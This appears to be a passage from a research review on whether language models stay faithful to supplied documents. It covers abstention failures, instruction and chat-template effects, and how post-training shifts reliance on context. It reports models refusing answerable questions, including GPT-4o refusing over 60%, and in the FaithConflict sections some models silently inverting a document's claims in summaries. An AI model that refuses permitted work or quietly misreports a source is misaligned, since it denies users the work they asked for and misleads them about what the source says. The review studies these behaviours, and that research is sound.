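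Telling a model to decline when it can't find the answer doesn't always work. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro groups of retrieved Wikipedia pages that lacked the page known to contain the answer. They told it to report when it couldn't find an answer, but it gave a false one 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing how to decline, made no significant difference.

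The amount of related text may also matter. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four models answered questions about patients' medical histories. On unanswerable questions, their average accuracy was 14.8% with the full history and 33.5% with only the parts that semantic search selected. However, the best way to select the text varied by model.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) edited answerable material to introduce defects such as missing information, contradictions and false premises. Models had to decline to answer and choose the right reason. The best model did both on 73.0% of the single-document items that called for refusal, and the best model on multi-document items did so on 47.4%. Neither larger models nor extended reasoning did consistently better. On single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals, but it also refused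 over 60% of the answerable questions.

### A model that always declined

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found a very different pattern in a control where the model received three true passages on unrelated subjects. The model abstained in all 147 runs. The study's main purpose was to measure what happens when someone tampers with retrieved documents.

The model did know most of the answers, since it got 83.7% right in a closed-book run, compared with 77.6% when it had untampered search results. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them, because the search had missed the relevant passage. Fasolino concludes that when a model is told to use only the context, the context replaces the model's own knowledge instead of competing with it.

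The closed-book run had no context, so the model was told to answer from its own knowledge rather than only from the context. The 83.7% therefore shows what the model could state when asked to, but not what it would do if it were told to answer only from the context and the context were empty.

The 147 runs also provide less evidence than 147 independent questions would, because they cover only 37 different questions, many of them repeated with little randomness in the output. Zero correct answers on 37 independent questions would still be compatible with a true rate of correct answers of up to about 8%. And declining was easy here, because a crude check for whether the passages mentioned the subject at all would have been enough.

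The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The same base model over-answered 48.7% of the time in the Pairwise Faithfulness Benchmark.

### How both results can hold

The studies differ most obviously in how close their passages came to containing the answer. Fasolino used off-topic passages, while Zhang and colleagues left nearly all the original evidence in place. Two other studies of Llama 3.1 8B fall somewhere in between.

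*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) also used a 4-bit version. When the model received passages that a search engine had ranked highly but that lacked the answer, it answered at most 3.6% of the time, so an on-topic passage was not enough to make it answer. Replacing the answer in a relevant passage with a false one raised the rate to 74.3% on questions from *Natural Questions*, despite an explicit rule to abstain when the context was insufficient. Either copying or reading the passage would explain this pattern.

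Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two parts. Some of the material invited a false inference. For example, it stated that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge, but not whether healthcare would then be free. When instructed to stay within the material, Llama made unsupported claims about 6% of the missing parts.

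Here are the four results for the same base model, all from prompts that asked it to rely on the supplied text:

| Study | What the text contained | Answered without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fasolino | Unrelated facts | 0% |
| Setiawan | Related passages without the answer | 0–3.6% |
| Mohammadi | Answers to other parts of the question | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Most of the original evidence | 45–57%, depending on the subset |

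The order fits the idea that models over-answer more as the text gets closer to sufficient. But the jump from 6% to around half is large, and the studies also used different questions, scoring methods and sampling temperatures. Zhang and colleagues sampled replies at temperature 1.0, which allows much more randomness than Fasolino's 0.1 or Setiawan's zero.

Whether the model reasons before or after deciding to answer may be just as important. Zhang and colleagues asked for reasoning before the answer, while Setiawan required the model to choose "answer" or "abstain" before writing any reasoning. In the Cabello example, the model inferred a language from a birthplace during its reasoning, and thinking mode usually increased over-answering. Asking a model to reason first may give it more chances to infer an answer when it should abstain.

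The Pairwise Faithfulness Benchmark lacks an off-topic arm with the same questions, prompt, model and temperature. If Llama's over-answering fell from 48.7% to almost nothing in that arm, the closeness of the passage would explain most of the disagreement. If it stayed near half, the cause would have to be something else, such as the prompt or the sampling. A closed-book run on the same questions would also show how many of them the model could answer from memory.

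*SURE-RAG* (2026) tests each question with full, partial, related but insufficient, and irrelevant evidence. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) order contexts from weakly related to more than sufficient and measure whether a model starts answering at the first sufficient one. Running either design on an ordinary model with a fixed prompt would show whether over-answering rises gradually as evidence is added or jumps when only one fact is missing.

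Nearly all these prompts tell the model what to do when evidence is missing, so a model that stops answering at exactly the right point might be following a habit triggered by that instruction. Mohammadi also ran the test without the instruction, introducing the text only as "your reference material". Llama's rate of unsupported claims about the missing parts rose from 6% to 90%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0% to 71%. The test is small, with 30 cases written by one person, but the effect is too large to be noise. However, the instruction was a request as well as a cue, so without it the models may simply have assumed they were allowed to add what they knew.

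## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the document

When Mohammadi removed the instruction to stay within the reference material, both the request and the cue changed. Other experiments keep the document fixed and separate the two more carefully. Some change what the user wants, for example by asking for an answer from the model's own knowledge. Others keep the request the same but change how it is presented, for example by varying how forcefully it is worded or which markers the software puts around the message. If a model has a grounding disposition, only changes to what the user wants should affect its behavior much.

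### Telling the model to ignore the document

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested two instructions on 100 PopQA questions. Each question came with a planted false sentence, labeled "Document", that stayed the same under both instructions. One instruction told the model to use only the document and no prior knowledge. The other told it to answer from its own knowledge, warned that the document might contain errors, and added "Use your own knowledge, not the document."

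With the document-only instruction, all five models gave the planted answer 100% of the time. With the own-knowledge instruction, GPT-5.5 gave it 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

All these percentages leave out replies that matched neither the planted answer nor the model's stored one. Working back from the published rates gives the following counts for the own-knowledge instruction:

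| Model | Planted answer | Stored answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini almost always avoided the planted answer, but it gave its stored answer less than half the time. The scoring used string matching, so the "neither" category could include new guesses, refusals and correct answers in unexpected wording.

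The high figures for Llama and DeepSeek mean that they often answered from a document they had been told not to use. This is partly because they did not always know the answer. DeepSeek answered only 40% of the full set of PopQA questions correctly without a document, and a model that doesn't know the answer may fall back on the document. But on the third of questions about the most-viewed subjects, DeepSeek still gave the planted answer 39% of the time and Llama 27%, compared with 0–3% for the other three models.

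The low figures for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini are good evidence against pure copying. The planted sentence was the same under both instructions, so something other than its presence must determine whether these models repeat it. The figures don't help much to distinguish a disposition from a habit, though, because "Use your own knowledge" is also a stock phrase, and a model could have learned to react to it without any wider grasp of what users want. A harder test would state the user's intent in one format during training and in another afterwards, as Minder and colleagues did.

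The same paper's simplest prompt had no label and no instruction about sources, yet four of the five models nearly always adopted the planted answer. These models evidently don't need a phrase like "only the document" to follow a document that answers the question. Removing the instruction made a very large difference in Mohammadi's test, but there the document lacked part of the answer. The instruction may matter mainly when the source doesn't fully answer the question.

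### Having the answer and not giving it

In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) gave five open models misleading passages from three sets of questions, with one of two instructions. The strict instruction was to answer according to the context. The truth-seeking instruction was to treat the context as possibly misleading and to prefer the factually correct answer if the two conflicted. The researchers also asked the questions with no passage, which helps show whether the models that followed the document could have answered correctly without it.

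These are averages over the three sets:

| Model | True answer, no passage | Passage's answer, strict instruction | True answer, truth-seeking instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 82% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67% | 78% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 79% | 13% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61% | 81% | 32% |

Across all five models, the truth-seeking instruction lowered the rate of misleading answers from about 81% to 58%. The models gave the true answer only 26% of the time, compared with 68% without a passage. The instruction therefore helped much less than the models' knowledge would have allowed.

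The truth-seeking instruction left the model to judge whether the passage was misleading, and a model might reasonably rely on a fluent passage over its own memory, so this result is not quite disobedience. *Three Regimes* told the model not to use the document at all, which is easier to follow.

Sun and colleagues also told models to ignore the passage entirely, and found that even a strong recent model often failed to do so. They built a separate test for each model from questions with two or more defensible answers. They asked the model in several wordings whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others. Then they added a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model's answer was that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars,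 a plausible contradiction might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

The prompt told the model to ignore everything it had been given and answer from its own belief. GPT-5.2 chose its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage's contradiction was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausible. The last figure is far worse than GPT-5.5's performance in *Three Regimes*. The questions probably explain some of the difference, because a belief about a disputed matter is easier to dislodge than one about who directed a film. The format may also explain some of it. The models could choose more than one of the four options, so a reply that included both the model's own answer and the passage's would have counted as a failure.

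GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the opposite request, to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The passage's plausibility should not have affected a model that fully understood either request, because the user had already specified which source to use.

The same weakness appeared when Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o as a grader. They gave it a reference answer and told it not to check facts or rely on world knowledge. One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". One reply agreed but repeated an absurd passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 replies, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90.

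### Ranking the two sources

Many users want something between "only the document" and "only your own knowledge". Wu and colleagues tested all nine combinations of instruction and passage from the earlier table about the capital of France on two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They placed at most one relevant passage at a random position among up to 999 irrelevant ones.

The strictest score counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all nine combinations. No model reached 50% on any of the three datasets, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes scored close to zero. Even a model that got each combination right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all nine right on only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of questions. Still, where Llama-3.1-8B scored near zero, it almost never adapted to the full range of requests.

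Even when the passage contained the right answer, the context-only instruction lowered accuracy compared with the instructions that allowed memory, by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that models got wrong under the context-only instruction but right under one of the others. "I don't know" made up at least 52% of these errors for every model and dataset, and 98% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors on one dataset.

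The context-only instruction may have made the models too ready to decline, since it told them to say "I don't know" if the context was unhelpful. Another possibility is that the models sometimes failed to find the relevant passage. Because the matching passages agreed with what the models already knew, a model could then still answer from memory under the other two instructions, but it would have been right to decline under the context-only one. Distinguishing these two explanations would require questions that the models can't answer from memory.

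When a passage conflicted with memory, switching to the context-only instruction lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 points for Llama models but raised it by nearly 20 for Qwen models. If both families were simply following the instruction, their accuracy should have moved in the same direction, or at least not so far apart. The difference looks more like a result of how each developer trained its models.

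### The same request in stronger words

The experiments described so far change the meaning of the request, which unavoidably changes its wording too. Changing only the wording is a cleaner test of cues. Sun and colleagues did this on a small scale, with openings that ranged from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". A reader might take the first as slightly more permissive, but would use the same source either way.

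For Mistral-7B, the average score across tasks rose only from 45.7% with the weak wording to 49.5% with the strong wording. For OLMo2-7B, it fell from 45.2% to 30.8%, even though people often add such emphatic wording to make a model more obedient. Neither a grounding disposition nor a simple habit of obeying "only" and "must" would predict this drop. The wording may just have been unfamiliar to the model.

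Sun and colleagues conclude that instruction strength changes the overall scores but not the pattern across passages. Their figures for Mistral on the context-only task don't clearly support this. With the neutral wording, Mistral scored 45% when the passage agreed with its belief and 58% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. In their main experiment the order was reversed, with scores of 65% and 29%. The pattern therefore seems to depend on some detail of the set-up other than instruction strength.

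The "Of course" in Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts had a larger effect on Qwen3-14B, but unlike some other parts of a prompt, that phrase has some meaning to the user.

### Removing the chat template

Chatbot software wraps each user message in special markers that show where the user's turn starts and where the model's reply should begin. Developers introduce this wrapping, called a chat template, during post-training. The template contains no information about which source to use, so removing it changes almost nothing but the prompt's form.

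Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, measured its effect with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid one sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that the sentence answered. The score was

recall = keywords from the sentence that appear in the reply / all its keywords

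They averaged this over 400 tests, combining 20 text lengths with 20 positions for the sentence. For each of eight open models, they compared the original text predictor with the instruction-tuned version, which they ran both with and without its chat template.

Llama-2-13B-Chat had a recall of 0.921 with the template and 0.958 without it. The other seven models also did better without the template. The improvement, averaged over several wordings where available, ranged from 0.2 to 14.6 percentage points and was less than about 3 points for half the models. With the template, six of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse than the base models they were tuned from.

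Removing a few markers brought back most of the ability to find the sentence, so instruction tuning had not erased it. The request was also clear, since all four wordings Wang and colleagues used named the supplied text as the source, and two said to use "only" that text.

This is good evidence that a meaningless marker can change how well a model uses its context. But the model hadn't learned to ground its answers only when cued, because the familiar marker *reduced* its use of the context. A model that depended on its template for grounding would have done worse when Wang and colleagues removed the template.

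The test also measures only whether a model finds a sentence, not whether it prefers that sentence to a conflicting memory. The models are old and fairly small (7 to 27 billion parameters). The two 8K-context models at the end of Wang and colleagues' results lost less than a point with the template on, so the effect was already small in some models of that generation. It could have disappeared in current models or reappear in longer and harder documents.

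### Where the attention went

Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' attention. When a model produces a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens before it, and the weights determine how much information the head takes from each. For the first token of the answer, they added up the weight on the user's text and the weight on the start of the reply, which they had supplied. They left out the template's own markers and rescaled the rest so that the extra tokens wouldn't distort the comparison. They did this for one head in a middle layer, the one that put the most weight on the user's text.

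In every model, the template lowered the share of attention on the user's text and raised the share on the reply. A model that learns in training to rely less on what users supply might show this pattern. But attention to the user's text also fell in models that still found the sentence every time, so a fall in attention doesn't always cause a failure.

To test the link more directly, they increased the weight on the user's text by hand. They multiplied the weight on all other tokens by a number α below 1 and rescaled the total to 1. If the user's text originally has a weight of 0.6 and α is 0.5, its new weight is

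0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.75

This raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall from 0.921 to 0.938, a little under half of the improvement from removing the template. That result may overstate the gain, because Wang and colleagues chose the α that worked best on this same test. On DROP, which has reading questions that require arithmetic, the model's score fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias.

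### A cue made on purpose

If training can teach a model to neglect its context when one marker appears, it should also be able to teach the model to use its context when a different marker appears. Wang and colleagues tried to teach this by adding a special token to the model's vocabulary.

They suspected that the neglect came from training conversations in which the model already knew the answer and didn't need the user's text, so they used a small tuned model to score every reply in three public training sets. For each token of a reply, they took the highest weight that any attention head put on the user's messages, then averaged these weights over the reply. If the average was above 0.6, they added the special token to the end of the user's message. Only 10% to 23% of the messages qualified, depending on the training set.

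The researchers trained three models on each set with and without the special token. At test time, they added the token to every prompt for the models trained with it. On SQuAD, where each answer is in a supplied paragraph, all nine of these models did better than their counterparts trained without it, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On the needle-in-a-haystack test, six improved, two were already perfect and one got slightly worse. The largest change was for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.70, but its score for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

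This habit depends on a cue by design. The token has no meaning in ordinary language, and the training encourages the model to rely more on the user's text when the token is present. A stock phrase in the training data could become the same kind of cue by accident. Wang and colleagues had a related problem with one of their training sets, which used a few fixed prompt templates that resembled their test prompts, so they switched to a simpler wording for models trained on it.

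However, they tested the models trained with the token only when it was present, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on it. If the models did just as well without the token, the training would have improved their use of context generally. If they did worse than ordinary models, the training would have made grounding depend on a token that most users wouldn't know about. The models may also have learned to associate the token with other features of the selected conversations, such as their style, as Wang and colleagues note.

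### What grounding leaderboards hold fixed

Developers often compare models on public grounding benchmarks, and one of the best known always includes the cue. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to rely exclusively on the document. Jacovi and colleagues checked all the prompts by hand and discarded any that lacked this instruction.

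The instructions vary in wording. One says to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and another forbids "external sources and prior knowledge", so a model is less likely to succeed by reacting to one exact phrase. But the task and the marker always agree, because the benchmark contains no prompts that ask for grounding less directly and none where the document is present and the user wants something else.

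Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same prompts for the second version and replaced the models that grade the replies. A reply passes only if it addresses the request and every claim that needs support has it. Their December 2025 results, which predate today's strongest models, include a separate test of factual questions without a document:

| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
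|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Even with an explicit instruction, the best model failed on about a quarter of the prompts. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3 Pro had much more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 5 points lower on grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

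The graders are imperfect, so small differences between models call for some caution. The two grading models agreed with people on 76% and 72% of 320 test replies. People had rated about four-fifths of those replies as grounded, so a grader that approved every reply would have agreed with them more often, but it would have caught no failures. The graders may also make the same mistake as GPT-4o in the toothache example, where its own knowledge affected a judgment that should have depended only on the supplied text.

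Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether a model has a disposition or a habit, for the same reason as with *FaithEval*.

Deleting the instruction from every FACTS prompt wouldn't solve this. One user saw window-washing robots online and asks how they work and what they mean for window washers. Without the instruction, a helpful answer could go well beyond the attached document. Another names a French hospital whose researchers published a study of pregnancy outcomes and asks for a summary of the complications they studied. That request clearly concerns the attached study, with or without the instruction. If a model added outside findings to the summary only when the instruction was missing, that behavior would be hard to explain as a sensible reading of the request.

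## What ordinary post-training does to reliance on sources

Testing a finished model can't show which part of its training made it follow a document. A few studies have instead tracked models during post-training that doesn't specifically aim at faithfulness. Reliance on documents increases at first, but much of the gain can disappear later in the same training run, even though many of the training examples include a document.

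### Reliance that rises and then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three base models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three public sets of instructions and replies (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat). As training went on, they measured how often each model followed the prompt when it contradicted stored knowledge. One test used biographies of 500 real people in which a program had swapped details such as names. Another asked 400 questions about ChatGPT-written passages describing invented world events. The third gave no document and asked for a phrase that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy" rather than the usual "fonder".

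During training on TULU, Llama2-7B's score on the conflict tests rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Its score on the invented events alone rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The same pattern appeared across the three datasets and model families. The peak often came well before the model had seen every training example once, and telling the model to prioritise the context didn't prevent the fall.

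Meanwhile, the average score on standard tests of maths, general knowledge, science and reading kept improving. A developer who watched only those scores would have missed the change. The reading test was SQuAD, whose passages are true, so a model can score well while relying less on them.

Later training reversed most of this model's early gain, but its final 35% is still slightly above the starting 30%. Some of the early gain may come from the base model learning to answer questions instead of continuing the text.

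*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their base models in three model families. When a passage tersely contradicted the stored answer without giving evidence, the instruction-tuned models followed it substantially less often than the base models did. This difference was specific to such passages. Sometimes the models gave neither the passage's answer nor the stored one, which Gemma did on 48 prompts after instruction tuning and on none before.

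Being wary of a bare assertion makes sense if the user wants the truth, so that change could reflect better judgment of evidence. Goyal and colleagues' result is harder to explain that way, because the fall also occurred with full passages and with the altered saying, where the user clearly wants the word "heavy".

### Training examples that don't need their context

Goyal and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the fall. One was that the model had learned new facts during fine-tuning that competed with the false ones in the tests. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals, so the researchers removed those examples and tested the model on false capitals. Its reliance on the context still rose and then fell.

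The training data might also have contained too few examples that depend on a document, which is close to what Wang and colleagues suspected. But reliance on the source still fell when Goyal and colleagues trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that included an input text. It even fell when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

The result depended on whether the model needed the text to answer. Suppose one training example states that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument she played, and another does the same for Einstein. The model can answer the Emmy question only by reading the passage, but it may already know the answer about Einstein. In the Einstein example, as with the passage that correctly names Paris as the capital of France, reading and remembering lead to the same answer, so training can strengthen either one.

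To find such examples, they removed the context and measured how surprising the target answer was to the model. The usual measure is perplexity, which for an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *pᵢ* is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

If a model without the passage gives the single token "violin" a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at a probability of 0.01 it is 100. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity, training barely reduced reliance on the context. With the same filter on SQuAD, training didn't reduce it at all. The smaller dataset can't explain this, because keeping only the examples with an input text removed far more data and didn't help. However, training on the filtered Alpaca data produced lower scores on the standard benchmarks than training on the full dataset.

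Some fine-tuning examples require the model to use the context only for the start of the answer. If the prompt names a country and asks for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the country's name to predict the first player. During fine-tuning, the model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, so the first player's name reveals the country, and the model can recall the other players from memory.

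### Why the fall comes later

To explain the timing, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input has a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The score for a possible answer is roughly

score = *c* × support from the context word + *s* × support from the subject

where *c* and *s* are the shares of attention on those two words. (The full formula has a similar term for the relation.) Some training examples need the context word. In the others, pretraining has already linked the subject to the answer, and the subject supports it more strongly than the context word does.

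Training changes a model most on the examples it gets wrong, because the size of the update grows with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct answer. At first, the model gets the examples that need the context wrong, so the first update shifts attention towards the context word. Once the model does well on them, examples with a known subject account for more of the remaining error. The subject is the stronger clue in these examples, so the next update shifts attention back to it.

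A conflict test such as "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital" shows the effect. Suppose the context word "Chiang Mai" gives the answer Chiang Mai a support of 4, the subject "Thailand" gives Bangkok the same support, and the relation "capital" is ignored. With 40% of attention on the context word and 60% on the subject, Chiang Mai scores 1.6 and Bangkok scores 2.4. If the model has to choose between the two, the probability of Chiang Mai is 1/(1 + *e*^0.8), or 31%. If the first update raises attention on the context word to 70%, that probability rises to 83%. If the second lowers this attention to 50%, the probability falls to 50%.

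Goyal and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, the rise and fall occur for some learning rate if at least half the training examples need the context. The proof covers only two updates of a very small model, so it shows that the mechanism can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Llama. In Llama, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, but they don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

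They derived two more effects that make the problem worse. Adding training examples of pure recall, with no context, increases the model's attention to the subject. During training, the model can also memorize the answers to examples that originally required the context, so it no longer needs the context for those examples.

The theory suggests training on false contexts, where the subject is a misleading clue to the answer. Goyal and colleagues expanded Alpaca by 10% with such examples. The model then relied more on the context for the altered biographies, which resembled the new examples, but not for the altered sayings. Its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. Expanding TULU by 1% with such examples had little effect.

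They also tried training only the weights that control attention, so that the model would store fewer new facts. This helped with invented events but not with biographies or sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores. Reliance on sources fell on all three tests, but each remedy helped mainly on one, which suggests that neither gave the model a general tendency to rely on sources.

### Training with and without passages

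Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, took 29,000 instructions and replies and trained two versions of each of three base models. One version saw relevant passages before the corresponding sentences of the replies, and the other saw no passages. Lee and colleagues then tested both with passages on eleven sets of questions, one of which contained knowledge conflicts. The scores were:

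| Base model | All eleven sets, trained without passages | All eleven sets, trained with passages | Conflict set, trained without passages | Conflict set, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Every model improved by at least 11 points on the conflict set, but not on every other set. Llama 2 lost almost 10 points on one, for example, and Qwen2.5 lost about 6 on another. Scores on tests of general language understanding hardly changed.

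The training also changed what the models attended to while answering. The version of Llama 3.1 trained without passages attended most to the passage on 23.6% of tokens and most to its own reply on 51.1%. The version trained with passages attended most to the passage on 60.6% of tokens and most to its own reply on 31.7%. But it did worse than the other version when neither had a passage, so it had become more dependent on what the prompt supplied.

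This is consistent with the rise and fall in reliance that Goyal and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues compared two finished versions and didn't track either through training. A model trained with passages could lose some of its reliance on them and still rely on them more than a model trained without them.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models on facts that either matched or contradicted what the base model knew, again with and without passages. Models trained on false facts without passages memorised more of them and forgot more of their earlier knowledge than models trained with passages. The models trained with passages also did better whenever the test included a passage, whether the passage was true or false.

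Some of the effect carried over to images. Lee and colleagues turned the language models into models that describe pictures, giving both versions the same training on images. The versions that had learned from text passages scored about 18 points higher on a test that GPT-4 graded with a heavy penalty for invented details. Their advantage was about 9 points with the original grading and under 1 point on POPE, another test of invented details. The larger gains suggest something broader than a response to a text label such as "Context:", but they don't show whether these models can distinguish tasks that call for grounding from those that don't.

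Mixing both kinds of training data in equal parts gave the best balance in a single model. Using two models worked better still, with a simple rule that sent a question to the model trained with passages whenever the prompt included a passage. This is a reasonable practical fix, but it deliberately uses the presence of a document as the cue, so the question about what a pupil should have written in a geography test would go to the wrong model.

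### Documents that differ only in their claim

These studies cover only the SFT stage. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) later measured faithfulness after several stages, using a dataset called FaithConflict. It has 940 pairs of documents, and the two documents in each pair differ only in their central claim. In one pair, one document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions.

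The prompt asks for a one-sentence summary. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, compares the summary with the document and gives it one of eight labels. Here is how they would apply to the false document about infants:

| Summary | Label | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Faithful | Yes |
| The same, plus a separate note that this contradicts medical advice | Disclaimer | Yes |
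| A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Hedging | No |
| A study falsely claims this. | Editorial label | No |
| A study confirmed this. However, doctors advise the opposite. | Added correction | No |
| This is a parody of a medical study. | Reframing | No |
| I can't summarise this document. | Refusal | No |
| A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | Silent inversion | No |

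The main measure is

FaithGap = % faithful when the claim fits the model's knowledge − % faithful when it doesn't

Llama-3.1-70B summarised 95.7% of the agreeing documents faithfully and 69.6% of the opposing ones, a gap of 26.1 points. All 22 model versions in the study had a gap, ranging from 3.8 points for a version of Tulu-3 8B without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every version summarised at least 94% of the agreeing documents faithfully, so they were all able to do the task.

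Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama-3.1's gap rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion. The gap also varied by subject, averaging 30.7 points for health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes, 16.8 for ordinary facts and maths, and about zero for contested questions.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the gap appears only when a model has a confident belief about the question. The contested questions are a somewhat doubtful control, because they include claims that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated and that slavery gave enslaved people food, shelter and protection. Models probably have confident beliefs that contradict those claims.

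### Open and hidden departures

The scoring is stricter than source-faithfulness requires. A response that adds a correction fails unless the correction is clearly separate, even though the reader can still tell exactly what the document says. A refusal also fails, although it misreports nothing. The judge's instructions list "according to the document" as hedging, but those words only attribute the claim to its source.

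Claude failed on 33.3% of the opposing documents. Refusals accounted for 19.4 percentage points of that, and corrections it added to factual and mathematical claims accounted for about 6 more, so readers could see at least three quarters of its failures. On the documents about misinformation and stereotypes, it silently inverted only 1.3% of claims.

After preference training, Tulu-3 70B had a similar gap of 31.2 points, but its failures were much worse. It reversed 23.9% of all opposing claims, and 46.9% of those about misinformation and stereotypes, without any indication that it had done so. Someone who read only the summary would think the document had made the opposite claim.

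The judge seems reliable under these rules. Five people labelled 100 items as faithful or not, and their majority verdict matched the judge's every time. But the sample is small and came from a single model's outputs.

### The jump after preference training

The developers of the open models Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 release versions from several stages of post-training. For all four sizes that Zahraei and colleagues tested, the gap in summaries at least doubled between SFT and DPO, rising from 4.2 to 31.2 points for Tulu-3 70B. Later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed the gaps by less than 4 points.

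Between the SFT and DPO stages of Tulu-3 70B, the share of faithful summaries on misinformation and stereotypes fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues describe this as a shift from visible hedging to hidden inversion. But the SFT version already inverted claims more often than it hedged them (6.2% versus 2.3%), and hedging rose slightly after DPO.

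They also tried three other tasks on the same documents. One asked a question about the study's conclusion, another asked whether the document supported a stated claim, and a third asked the model to extract the conclusion in the document's own words. These are the FaithGaps, in points:

| Model and stage | Summary | Question | Support | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, SFT | 6.3 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 1.2 |
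| Tulu-3 8B, DPO | 26.1 | 23.2 | 31.4 | 12.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B, SFT | 4.2 | 13.0 | 34.1 | 1.0 |
| Tulu-3 70B, DPO | 31.2 | 35.1 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B, SFT | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, DPO | 11.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-3 32B, SFT | 12.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B, DPO | 24.7 | 14.8 | 22.8 | 5.7 |

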